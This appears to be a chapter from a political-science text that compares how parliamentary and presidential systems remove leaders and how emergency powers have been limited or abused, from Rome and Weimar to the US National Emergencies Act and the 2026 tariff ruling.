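Parliamentary government supplies two of Hamilton's four ingredients of energy, secure support and sufficient legal powers, more fully than the American system does. It weakens unity, because a prime minister needs the cabinet, and it does not guarantee a leader's term. A leader who keeps the backing of a parliamentary majority can still serve for a long time, as Margaret Thatcher did for eleven years in Britain and Angela Merkel did for sixteen in Germany.

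### Shared blame, and a successor by name

Cabinets address Hamilton's worry about shared blame through collective responsibility. Ministers may argue in private, but each must defend the final decision in public or resign, and losing a confidence vote brings down the whole cabinet. Bagehot told a story about an earlier prime minister, Lord Melbourne, whose cabinet had been discussing the duty on corn. Melbourne put his back to the door and asked whether they were going to lower the price or not. He said he did not much mind which answer they gave, as long as they all gave the same one.

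Swiss councillors follow a similar rule. But the House of Commons, unlike the Swiss parliament, can dismiss the whole cabinet at any time, without having to find out which ministers argued for what.

Ministers can also put pressure on the prime minister by resigning. Boris Johnson survived a confidence vote among Conservative members of Parliament in June 2022. Between 5 and 7 July, more than fifty ministers and aides left his government, faster than he could replace them, and he announced that he would resign. The leaders of the US Justice Department had threatened Trump with resignation in January 2021, but they could only stop one appointment. The British ministers could end the government because they were also part of the majority that kept Johnson in office.

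A legislature can do harm if it removes governments without being able to replace them. After the German election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held 319 of the 608 seats in the Reichstag. They could bring down any chancellor, though they would never have formed a government together. Chancellors came to depend on the president, who governed by emergency decree and appointed Adolf Hitler in January 1933.

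West Germany's 1949 constitution therefore allowed the new parliament, the Bundestag, to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. This procedure, called the constructive vote of no confidence, requires a majority of all members and at least 48 hours between the motion and the vote.

The Bundestag has voted on such a motion twice. In April 1972 Rainer Barzel came two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt. East Germany's secret police had bribed at least one member of Barzel's own side. A close confidence vote is open to the same kind of interference as the Polish Sejm, which Poland's neighbours could paralyse by bribing a single deputy. In October 1982 a small party switched coalition partners, and Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt by 256 votes to 235. Naming a successor need not take long. In Spain, which has a similar rule, Pedro Sánchez became prime minister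 in 2018 a week after his party submitted its motion.

### Three days in May 1940

Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940, and by early May British troops were leaving the centre of the country in defeat. On 7 May the Commons began a debate on the campaign. Leo Amery, a senior Conservative, attacked his own party's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, with words Oliver Cromwell had once used to a parliament: "In the name of God, go." The next day the opposition Labour Party announced that it would force a vote. The motion was only to adjourn, but everyone treated it as a question of confidence. The government won by 281 to 200, a majority of 81 when it normally had more than 200. About 40 of its usual supporters had voted against it, and many others had stayed away.

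On 9 May Chamberlain discussed who should succeed him with Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, and Winston Churchill, who ran the navy. Halifax did not want the post. Chamberlain asked the Labour leaders whether they would serve under him, and they went to consult their party. On the morning of 10 May Germany attacked the Netherlands and Belgium, and for a few hours Chamberlain thought he should stay. Labour then replied that it would join a coalition under someone else. He resigned, and the king appointed Churchill that evening. On 13 May the Commons approved the new government by 381 votes to none.

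Chamberlain lost office because his own side was no longer united behind him and a wartime coalition was impossible under him. He had won his vote in the Commons, and nobody had accused him of a crime. Congress could not have removed a US president so easily.

| Office | Grounds needed | Votes needed | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| British prime minister | None | A majority of those voting in the Commons | Whoever can command a majority, perhaps after an election |
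| German chancellor | None | A majority of all Bundestag members | The successor named in the motion |
| US president, by impeachment | Treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanours | A majority of the House, then two-thirds of the senators present | The vice president |
| US president, for incapacity | Inability to do the job | If the president objects, the vice president and most of the cabinet, then two-thirds of both houses | The vice president, as acting president |

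Even the fastest presidential impeachment, Trump's second, took a month from the House's charge to the Senate's verdict. More than two years passed between the Watergate burglary and Nixon's resignation. The limited grounds for impeachment matter at least as much as the delay, because a president who loses a military campaign through bad judgement has not committed an impeachable offence.

Parties may also find prime ministers easier to drop than presidents. Martínez-Gallardo, Love and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executive Approval Dynamics in Presidential and Parliamentary Democratic Regimes* that direct election ties voters to a president personally, while a prime minister's dependence on the legislature helps build more stable parties. A party with its own base of voters has less to lose by changing its leader.

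The events of 1940 give only mixed support for quick removal. Churchill had directed much of the naval campaign in Norway and was at least as responsible as Chamberlain for its failure. A few party leaders chose him in private to replace Chamberlain. France, which also had a parliamentary government, changed prime ministers in March 1940 and again in June. The second change brought in Marshal Philippe Pétain, who asked Germany for an armistice. In July the French parliament voted 569 to 80 to give him the power to write a new constitution. The German army had already beaten France by then, so the confidence vote did not cause the disaster. But a legislature that can replace a leader in days may choose badly when it is frightened.

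### Linz's case against presidents

The political scientist Juan Linz argued in "The Perils of Presidentialism" (1990) that presidential systems put democracy at risk. The president and the legislature have each won an election, so each can claim to speak for the people when they disagree, and no democratic principle settles which is right. In a parliamentary system only the legislature has that claim, and a government that loses the legislature's support must leave office.

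Linz also objected to fixed terms, which keep a failed president in office and may push out a successful one. And he thought it dangerous for one person to win the whole executive. Salvador Allende, president of Chile from 1970 until the army overthrew him in 1973, took office after winning 36% of the vote, and his six-year term did not depend on finding partners for the rest of his programme. A party leader with 36% of the seats in a parliament would usually have needed a coalition to take office.

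Events in Peru soon fitted Linz's argument well. Alberto Fujimori, a university rector with no political career, won the presidency in 1990, but his party held only 32 of the 180 seats in the lower house. On 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was closing Congress and suspending the constitution, and he sent soldiers into the streets. Opinion polls put his support at about 80%. Under foreign pressure he held elections for a new assembly in November. His allies won, and the assembly wrote a constitution that let him stand again. He stayed in power until 2000. A prime minister with so few seats would have had to find partners, resign or call an election.

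In 1991, however, Peru's Congress had authorized Fujimori to legislate by decree on the economy and the war against the Shining Path guerrillas. He issued more than a hundred decrees, and the quarrel was largely over Congress's attempts to change some of them. The elected president and the elected Congress were in real conflict, as Linz would expect, but Fujimori was able to end it by force because the army supported him. In December 2022 another Peruvian president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving Congress. The armed forces refused to help him, and Congress removed him the same day.

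Donald Horowitz, who studied ethnic conflict, replied to Linz that parliamentary governments had collapsed too, especially in Africa after independence. The parliamentary system of Nigeria's first republic had let one region's politicians shut out the others. Nigeria's 1979 presidential constitution required a winner to show support across most of the states. Linz (1990) answered that the United States was an exception and admitted that he had left out the many varieties of parliamentary government.

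Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart warned in *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy* that switching to parliamentary government could make a country harder to govern if its parties were undisciplined. When legislators ignore their party leaders, a president can stay in office, but prime ministers may fall every few months. France had more than twenty governments between 1946 and 1958.

### How long each kind of democracy has lasted

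Adam Przeworski and three colleagues, including Cheibub, measured the difference in *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996). They classified the regimes of 135 countries in each year from 1950 to 1990, a total of 4,318 country-years, and counted a country as democratic if it held elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. The democracies included 50 parliamentary systems, 46 presidential ones and 8 mixtures. They estimated that a parliamentary democracy would last about 71 years on average and a presidential one about 20.

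Cheibub's later book, which covers 1946 to 2002, gives an expected life of 58 years for parliamentary democracies and 24 for presidential ones. These figures come from the yearly risk of becoming a dictatorship, which was 0.0171 for parliamentary systems and 0.0416 for presidential ones, not from the average age of democracies that ended. If the risk stays the same each year, the expected life is one divided by the risk. On the same assumption, a parliamentary democracy has a 71% chance of surviving twenty years (0.9829²⁰) and a presidential democracy has a 43% chance (0.9584²⁰).

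The gap is large, but Cheibub does not think presidents cause it. He tested the steps in Linz's argument and found that the evidence did not support several of them. Presidents form coalitions less often than prime ministers, but more often than Linz's theory predicts. Presidents without a legislative majority pass their programmes about as well as those who lead majority coalitions, and their democracies are no more likely to collapse.

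Cheibub attributed the more frequent breakdown of presidential democracies to a legacy of military rule. Democracies that follow a military dictatorship break down more often than those that follow a civilian one, under either system. Presidential democracies have more often followed military rule, above all in Latin America. Eighteen countries there had 9% of the world's people but 37% of its changes between democracy and dictatorship. Once he allowed for this history, the difference between the systems disappeared. He concluded that abandoning a presidential system to make democracy safer would be wasted effort.

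His result depends on the method of analysis. Cheibub and Limongi (2002) had earlier found that the gap remained when they held military origins constant. In a preliminary conference paper, *Measuring the Presidential Risk Factor*, Terry (2008) reran the book's analysis on democracies born before the end of the Cold War and found that presidential systems carried a higher risk. He found no clear effect among democracies born from 1990 to 2002. Many of these newer democracies held elections mainly because foreign governments wanted them to, and Terry thought they were too fragile for the form of government to make a measurable difference.

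Terry also revived Przeworski's argument that losers accept defeat when they expect more from doing so than from rebelling. As an invented example, suppose a presidential election gives the winner 100 points and the loser nothing, and the next election is five years away. In a parliamentary system, the winner gets 70 points, the loser gets 30 for seats and a share of influence, and the next election is three years away. Each side has an even chance next time, so the next election is worth 50 points to each side in both systems, but people value a benefit 10% less for each year they must wait. The presidential loser can expect 50 × 0.9⁵, or about 30 points, and the parliamentary loser can expect 30 + 50 × 0.9³, or about 66. If a rebellion were worth 40 points, only the presidential loser would be tempted to rebel. The parliamentary system's advantage shrinks if a single party wins a majority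 and shares nothing.

Military coups are also no longer the main danger. Milan Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* separates coups from takeovers by elected leaders and finds that the two differ in their timing and causes. A history of military rule is a natural explanation for coups, but it is less obviously relevant to what researchers call backsliding, in which a leader wins an election and then gradually disables the courts, the press and the opposition.

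Just the Social Facts' *Economics and/or politics?* (2025), an informal blog analysis, compared how often backsliding began under each system, using a list of episodes between 1995 and 2020. It began in 4 of 1,115 parliamentary country-years and 14 of 488 presidential ones, a yearly risk of about 0.4% against 2.9%. After adjustment for economic inequality, the odds of backsliding were about three and a half times as high in countries with an elected president, including mixed systems, as in parliamentary ones. The estimate rests on 23 episodes, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above one to about ten.

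In a much larger comparison, however, political scientists found no statistically significant difference overall between presidents and prime ministers in how far liberal democracy declined during their terms. They matched similar terms of office from a set of 1,358 in 98 countries since 1970. Populist leaders, who claim to speak for the real people against a corrupt elite, did more damage than others, and populist presidents did the most.

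Parliamentary democracies have lasted longer, but nobody has shown that adopting the system would make a country's democracy last longer. The evidence fits a more limited claim, that the power of removal helps when a leader is dangerous and the majority is willing to use it. Hungary had a dangerous leader, but the majority was not willing to remove him.

### A majority that keeps its leader

In 1976 Lord Hailsham, a Conservative politician and former head of the English judiciary, warned in a BBC lecture that Britain had become an "elective dictatorship". Parliament could change any law by a simple majority, the Commons could override the Lords, and the governing party controlled the Commons. The Labour government then in office had won 39% of the vote and a majority of three seats. Hailsham wanted a written constitution with a bill of rights and an elected second chamber. He returned to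 office in 1979 under Thatcher, whose governments adopted none of these reforms.

Britain's informal limits mostly held, but in Hungary a governing party used all the power that such a system allows. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53% of the vote but 68% of the seats, because the electoral system favoured the largest party. That was enough to amend the constitution, which required two-thirds of the members of Hungary's single chamber. When the constitutional court struck down a retroactive tax in October, the majority passed the tax again and took away most of the court's power over public finance. It had already changed the rules so that it could nominate judges without the opposition's agreement, and it then enlarged the court from eleven members to fifteen. In April 2011 it adopted a new constitution by 262 votes to 44.

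A new election law followed, and in 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the vote but kept two-thirds of the seats. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, includes Hungary among twelve backsliding countries that had become electoral autocracies, meaning they still held elections but no longer met the minimum standards of democracy.

Hungary has a constructive vote of no confidence like Germany's, so its parliament could have removed Orbán at any time by electing someone else. But the deputies whose votes were needed owed their seats to him and benefited from his power. As in the United States, party loyalty united the people who were supposed to check one another. Hungary also had no second chamber or separately elected presidency that an opponent might still have held.

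In April 2026 the voters removed Orbán. Péter Magyar, who had broken with Orbán's party two years earlier, won more than two-thirds of the seats, with help from the same election law. Orbán's system had been unfair, but he could still be beaten. Magyar inherited a president, a chief prosecutor and constitutional judges whom Orbán's majorities had chosen for long terms, along with many laws that only two-thirds of parliament can change. He has the votes to undo these arrangements and to install his own, so in 2026 Hungary still depends on the restraint of a single party.

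### A parliament that cannot choose

A parliamentary system can also fail because no majority forms. Belgium held an election on 13 June 2010. The largest party among Dutch speakers wanted to move much of the state's power to the regions, while the largest party among French speakers wanted to keep more of it with the national government. They also disagreed about voting rights in the suburbs of Brussels. Belgium did not get a new government until 6 December 2011, 541 days after the election. The talks succeeded soon after a rating agency downgraded the country's debt.

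Belgium kept working in the meantime. The outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Belgian law lets a government spend month by month at the previous year's rate, so there was no American-style shutdown. Parliament approved a budget, sent aircraft to the war in Libya and supported the rescue of a failing bank. The caretakers could deal with emergencies on which nearly everyone agreed, but they could not reform the state or make long-term choices about public debt. Belgium again had no majority government from December 2018 to October 2020.

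Some constitutions set a deadline for forming a government. If Spain's parliament has not approved a prime minister within two months of its first vote on a candidate, it dissolves automatically. This prevented a delay as long as Belgium's, but Spaniards had to vote twice within about six months, first in 2015–16 and again in 2019. An election can break a deadlock only if enough voters or parties change their minds.

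### Ackerman's constrained parliamentarianism

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, tried to keep the speed of parliamentary government while limiting what a majority could do with it. In "The New Separation of Powers" (2000) he advised new democracies not to copy the American constitution. He preferred "constrained parliamentarianism", and Germany was one of his models. A prime minister and cabinet would govern as long as they kept the support of one democratically elected chamber. A second chamber could have a limited role but could not bring down the government, which would avoid a conflict between equal powers.

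Ackerman placed the limits elsewhere, separating powers by the kind of work involved. Politicians would make policy, but a constitutional court would protect basic rights. Voters would approve major constitutional changes by referendum, so a temporary majority could not rewrite the rules on its own. He also wanted an "integrity branch" to investigate corruption, with members whose salaries the legislature could not cut, and a separate body to run elections fairly.

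The objection that protected officials answer to nobody also applies to an integrity agency. Ackerman replies that such an agency has a narrow task and does not govern. This reply is easier to defend for an auditor than for a regulator like the FTC.

South Africa has tested a similar mixture. Its parliament chooses the president and can remove them through a confidence vote, and its constitution provides for an independent investigator of official misconduct, the Public Protector. In 2014 the Protector found that President Jacob Zuma had benefited improperly from public spending on his private home, including a swimming pool and a cattle enclosure, and told him to repay part of the cost. Parliament, where his party had a large majority, cleared him. In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Protector's instructions were binding and that parliament had failed in its duty to hold him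 to account. Zuma paid and stayed in office, surviving a secret confidence vote in August 2017 by 198 votes to 177. He resigned in February 2018, after his party had chosen a new leader and threatened to vote him out.

The independent bodies could establish the facts and recover some of the money, but only the parliamentary majority could remove the president, and it took almost four years to do so. The independent bodies' own survival depended on rules that the governing party could not change alone. German politicians sought similar protection for their constitutional court in December 2024, when they moved its size and its judges' twelve-year terms from an ordinary statute into the constitution. Changing either now requires two-thirds of each chamber, whereas a simple majority of the Bundestag used to be enough. A two-thirds requirement would not have stopped Orbán in 2010, because he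 had two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's only chamber.

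## Temporary emergency powers and whether they end

A large majority takes time to assemble, and a government facing an invasion or an epidemic may not be able to wait for one. Most constitutions therefore divide power in ordinary times but let one person or a small group use it alone in a crisis. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that about 90% of the world's constitutions contain rules for emergencies.

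Rules for emergency powers have to specify who declares the emergency, who holds the extra power, how long it lasts, what it may not be used to change and who can end it. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter compared several countries' rules in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He concluded that whoever is given the power should not decide when the emergency begins or ends.

### The Roman dictatorship

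For about three hundred years, until 202 BC, Romans appointed a dictator when they thought their two consuls could not handle a crisis. A consul named the dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, and so gave up some of his own authority. Both consuls stayed in office but took the dictator's orders. Hamilton cited the office as proof that even a republic sometimes needed one man in command.

A Roman dictator was appointed for a specific task, often a war but sometimes only holding elections while the consuls were away. He depended on the Senate for money. His term ended within six months, and by custom he resigned earlier if he finished the task. In the most famous story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. The historian Livy told this story more than four centuries later, so the details may be legend.

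Livy also described how the Romans enforced the limit on a dictator's task. In 363 BC they appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, which they hoped would end a plague. He began to raise troops for a war instead. The tribunes, officials elected to protect ordinary citizens, all opposed him, and he resigned.

The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Their wars had moved overseas, where a dictator's six-month term was too short for a campaign, and the Senate gave generals commands that lasted for years. Soldiers who had once served for a season and gone home now depended on their general for plunder and land.

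Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, after capturing Rome in a civil war. Both consuls were dead, and he told the interim magistrate what he wanted. A law then made him dictator to write laws and settle the state, a task that excluded almost nothing. The law set no time limit and approved his acts in advance, including the killing of citizens without trial. Sulla rewrote the constitution and resigned within about three years.

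Julius Caesar removed the dictatorship's time limit in stages. He served as dictator for eleven days in 49 BC to hold elections, took the office again the next year for a longer period, received it for ten years in 46 BC and held it for life from early 44 BC. A group of senators killed him that March. Mark Antony then passed a law abolishing the dictatorship, but this did not restore the republic. Augustus later refused the title of dictator and ruled without it.

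Sulla and Caesar both had laws that authorized what they did, because nobody could safely vote against a man whose army controlled the city. The old six-month limit on dictatorships had worked when the dictator's soldiers were citizens with no reason to keep him in power. A dictator was safe under the same condition De Lolme set for a king, that his officers would refuse to follow him against the constitution.

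### Article 48 and the Enabling Act

Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 let the president take whatever measures were needed to restore public safety and order, with the army's help if necessary. He decided for himself when order was in danger. The chancellor had to countersign his decrees, but the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. The article set no time limit. The president could suspend seven listed rights, including personal liberty, free speech and the privacy of the home. The Reichstag could cancel any measure by a simple majority.

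Another article weakened this last rule by letting the president dissolve the Reichstag, the only body that could end his emergency.

Weimar Germany's first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, which probably helped the republic survive. In November 1923, during hyperinflation and on the night of Hitler's failed coup in Munich, Ebert gave executive power to General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army. Seeckt gave it back in early 1924. Ebert wanted the republic to last, and Seeckt was unwilling to overthrow it.

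In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the budget of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, and President Paul von Hindenburg put it into force by decree. When the Reichstag used its power to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a new version of the decree before the election. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared something worse. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only five in 1932, when the president issued about sixty emergency decrees. Deadlock among the parties had created the need for decrees, which then spared the parties from having to agree.

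Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire in the Reichstag building, President Hindenburg signed a decree on 28 February that suspended, until further notice, all seven rights that the Weimar constitution let the president suspend in an emergency. Police arrested thousands of communists and other opponents. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 had more written limits than Article 48. It let the cabinet make laws, including laws that departed from the constitution, but it was to expire after four years or when a different government took office. It also protected the Reichstag, the Reichsrat (the chamber of the federal states) and the powers of the president. The act needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present, and it passed by 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The government had kept all 81 communist deputies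 out, some of the Social Democrats were in custody or in hiding, and armed Nazis stood in the hall.

The Nazis abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934. When Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the president's powers. Hitler kept up the legal form of renewing the Enabling Act long after anybody could have refused. A Reichstag that contained only Nazis and their guests renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

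Article 48 of the Weimar constitution would have been safer if it had included an expiry date and barred the president from dissolving the Reichstag during an emergency. But better drafting would probably not have saved the republic in 1933, because by then the government was arresting Reichstag members who could have voted to end the emergency.

### The National Emergencies Act

The US Constitution has no clause like Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress. The law professor Michael McConnell argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that the founders deliberately left out such a clause. He cites Justice Robert Jackson, who suspected in the 1952 steel seizure case that the founders knew emergency powers "would tend to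 kindle emergencies".

Congress had nevertheless written many emergency powers into ordinary laws. In 1973 a Senate committee found about 470 such provisions and reported that the country had been under a declared emergency for forty years. In response, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. The act still lets the president declare an emergency, and it does not define the word. POGO's *Fact Sheet* lists three safeguards the act gave Congress: an emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress would consider every six months whether to end it, and the two houses could end it at any time by a resolution that did not need the president's signature.

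In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court removed the third safeguard. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives alone voted to reverse their decision. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. The National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that did not go to the president, so that provision was invalid too. Congress amended the act in 1985, and the president can now veto such a resolution. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51 before the ruling.

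In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to build a wall for which Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Under the original act, those votes would have ended it. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The only emergency Congress has ended by such a resolution is the covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, and President Joe Biden signed that resolution about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

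The yearly expiry has also had little effect, because the president can prevent it by issuing a short notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The oldest, which blocks Iranian government property, dates from November 1979, and Trump renewed it in November 2025. Another emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late. A Senate report summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2019) counted 34 emergencies in force in October 2019, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 by March 2026.

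In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* adds that earlier reports found no evidence that Congress had properly carried out its six-monthly reviews. It also cites Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under Bush, who wrote that nobody had decided to make the financial sanctions permanent, but officials found it unthinkable to let them lapse.

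Most of these emergencies freeze the property of foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, and few Americans notice them. Presidents have come to use them more as a routine tool of foreign policy than as a way to seize power at home. Trump has used the act more often and more widely than other presidents. Biden declared 11 emergencies in four years and Barack Obama 12 in eight, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. The Brennan Center lists 11 from the first eighteen months of Trump's second term. In August 2026 he declared another over the security of the electricity grid (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

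On his first day back in office, Trump declared an emergency over energy supply. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, points out that agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while the administration was obstructing wind farms. He concludes that supply was a pretext. A defender could answer that coal plants run when the wind drops, but Trump may not have to make that case in court, because courts often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question that they should not decide. Diamond also counts nearly 100 emergency provisions that require only the declaration.

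### The tariff ruling of 2026

Courts are more willing to decide what an emergency law allows. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over an unusual foreign threat can "regulate" imports, block them and freeze property. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and became the first president to use the act for tariffs, which he put on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner.

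On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Trump by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority that included two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the Court reasoned that regulating something does not usually mean taxing it, and that the government could not name any other federal statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. The Court also noted that the act lists eight verbs besides "regulate", such as "block" and "prohibit", and that none of them lets a president raise money.

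The six justices disagreed about whether to rely on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for action of extraordinary economic or political importance. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, and Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are no exception (quoted in Reason, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough.

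Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs are a normal way of controlling imports, and that two years before Congress passed the 1977 act, a court had read the same words in an earlier statute to allow them. The government had also argued that a president who may ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. This is a reasonable point about severity, but a ban raises no revenue. *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026) cites an estimate that importers had paid more than $200 billion under the tariffs. If a president could collect that much by declaring an emergency, Congress would no longer fully control taxation.

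The ruling shows that a court can stop a president while he still claims that an emergency exists. But it came more than a year after the first declaration, and the lower courts had left the tariffs in place during the appeals. The justices did not end any emergency, and a month later Trump renewed the one over the trade deficit. By November he had used other laws to keep most of the tariffs, according to an opinion article in The Business Times, *How Congress can give Americans what they want*.

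Congress had been slower than the Court. The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines, in calendar days, for voting on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward those deadlines for resolutions against the first tariff emergencies. On 11 February 2026 the House finally voted, 219 to 211, to end the Canadian emergency (The Lobby News, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*). Overriding a veto might have required 71 more votes.

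### Comparisons across countries

Famous cases may mislead because people remember the emergencies that ended badly. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared how often democracy declined with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), they found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the increase at 75%.

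Both figures are relative. If a democracy had a 5% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, a 59% increase would raise that chance to about 8%. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

The comparison also cannot show how much of the damage the emergency caused. A war or a wave of terrorism can weaken a democracy under any legal regime, and a leader who already plans to take power has a reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Their method may also miss cases such as India, where, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, the government has issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

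Bjørnskov and Voigt scored the emergency clauses in constitutions on how easily they let a government declare an emergency and how much power they then give the executive. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they compared the scores with what happened after natural disasters. More people died in disasters of similar severity where the executive gained more power, and governments did more harm to basic rights where an emergency was easier to declare.

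The researchers had not expected the result on deaths, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possibility is that badly governed countries both write stronger emergency clauses and build weaker houses and hospitals. The study therefore does not prove that a strong executive causes more deaths, but it offers no support for the usual argument that a country should accept some danger to its rights because a stronger executive will save more people.

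### Can law bind an executive in a crisis?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislatures and courts mostly cannot restrain the executive in a crisis. Legislators lack the information and time to manage the crisis themselves, so they give the executive broad powers and approve its actions afterwards. Judges step in late and fear misjudging a danger they do not understand. Posner and Vermeule regarded the National Emergencies Act and similar laws of the 1970s as failures for these reasons.

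On this theory, presidents still face political limits. A president needs public support, faces elections and has to persuade people that he is using his power honestly. He may therefore accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent body investigate. The theory predicts that in a crisis a popular president will get almost everything he asks for and an unpopular one will get less, regardless of the statutes.

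The votes after two American crises fit this prediction. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorized Bush to use force by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to none in the Senate. In September 2008, when Bush was very unpopular, the House rejected his first request for $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House agreed four days later, but Congress released the money in stages and added more supervision.

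Bruce Ackerman thought law could limit emergency powers more effectively if it became stricter as panic faded. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, he suggested letting the executive act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature approved it for two months. Renewing it for another two months would require 60% of the vote, the next renewal 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman expected legislators to approve almost anything just after an attack. As the threshold rose, a smaller minority could block renewal, so the government would have to persuade its opponents that the danger was still real.

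Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed a simpler change in the *ARTICLE ONE Act*. An emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and Congress would have to vote again each year. If an attack prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would begin when it first met again.

| Rule | If nobody in Congress votes | Support a president needs to keep an emergency going |
|---|---|---|
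| National Emergencies Act, as passed in 1976 | It continues if the president renews it | Half of one house |
| The same act since *Chadha* | It continues if the president renews it | Just over a third of one house |
| ARTICLE ONE Act (proposed) | It ends after 30 days | A majority of both houses, every year |
| Ackerman's proposal | It ends after a week or two | A majority, then 60%, 70% and 80%, every two months |

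Posner and Vermeule's argument is strongest for the first days of a crisis, when Ackerman would also let the executive act alone. It is weaker for later renewals. The Iranian emergency reached its fortieth renewal because the president could renew it alone and Congress could stop him only with enough votes to override a veto, not because of panic. The failure of the National Emergencies Act is therefore poor evidence of how a law would work if it made emergencies end by default. The 2019 vote against the border emergency suggests that legal details matter even under a determined president, since that vote would have ended the emergency under the 1976 rule.

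Their theory also depends on elections that a government can lose. Political pressure may have worked in the United States in November 2026, when voters angry about tariffs and the war with Iran helped the Democrats win Congress. It could not work in Germany after March 1933, because the government had used emergency powers to remove the opposition.

Ackerman's proposal also has a weakness, because a government can reach a high percentage of the votes cast when its opponents are absent. The Enabling Act won 83% of the votes cast, enough for his last step, but only 69% of all elected deputies. In February 2016 the French National Assembly voted 212 to 31 to extend the state of emergency declared after terrorist attacks in Paris. That was 87% of the votes but 37% of the Assembly's 577 members. The percentages would protect people better if they applied to all elected members, including those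 in prison.

The government must also be unable to repeal the rule. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Viktor Orbán rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. His supporters made up 69% of parliament, so Ackerman's 70% requirement would have ended these powers after four months. But he could have used his two-thirds majority to repeal that requirement first.

If the danger lasts for years, a high threshold for renewal may end emergency powers that are still justified. At 80%, just over a fifth of the legislature could block renewal, perhaps to extract an unrelated favour, which would be a milder form of Poland's liberum veto. Ackerman accepted this risk because he thought a long struggle should eventually be handled under ordinary law, with its usual protections.

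Governments can, however, use ordinary law to get around the limits. South Africa's constitution has a rule like Ackerman's, under which parliament may extend a state of emergency once by a majority of its members and afterwards only by 60%. When covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it month by month, and it lasted just over two years. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, after six extensions, but two days earlier a new law had made several of the police powers permanent. Trump did something similar when he moved his tariffs to other statutes.

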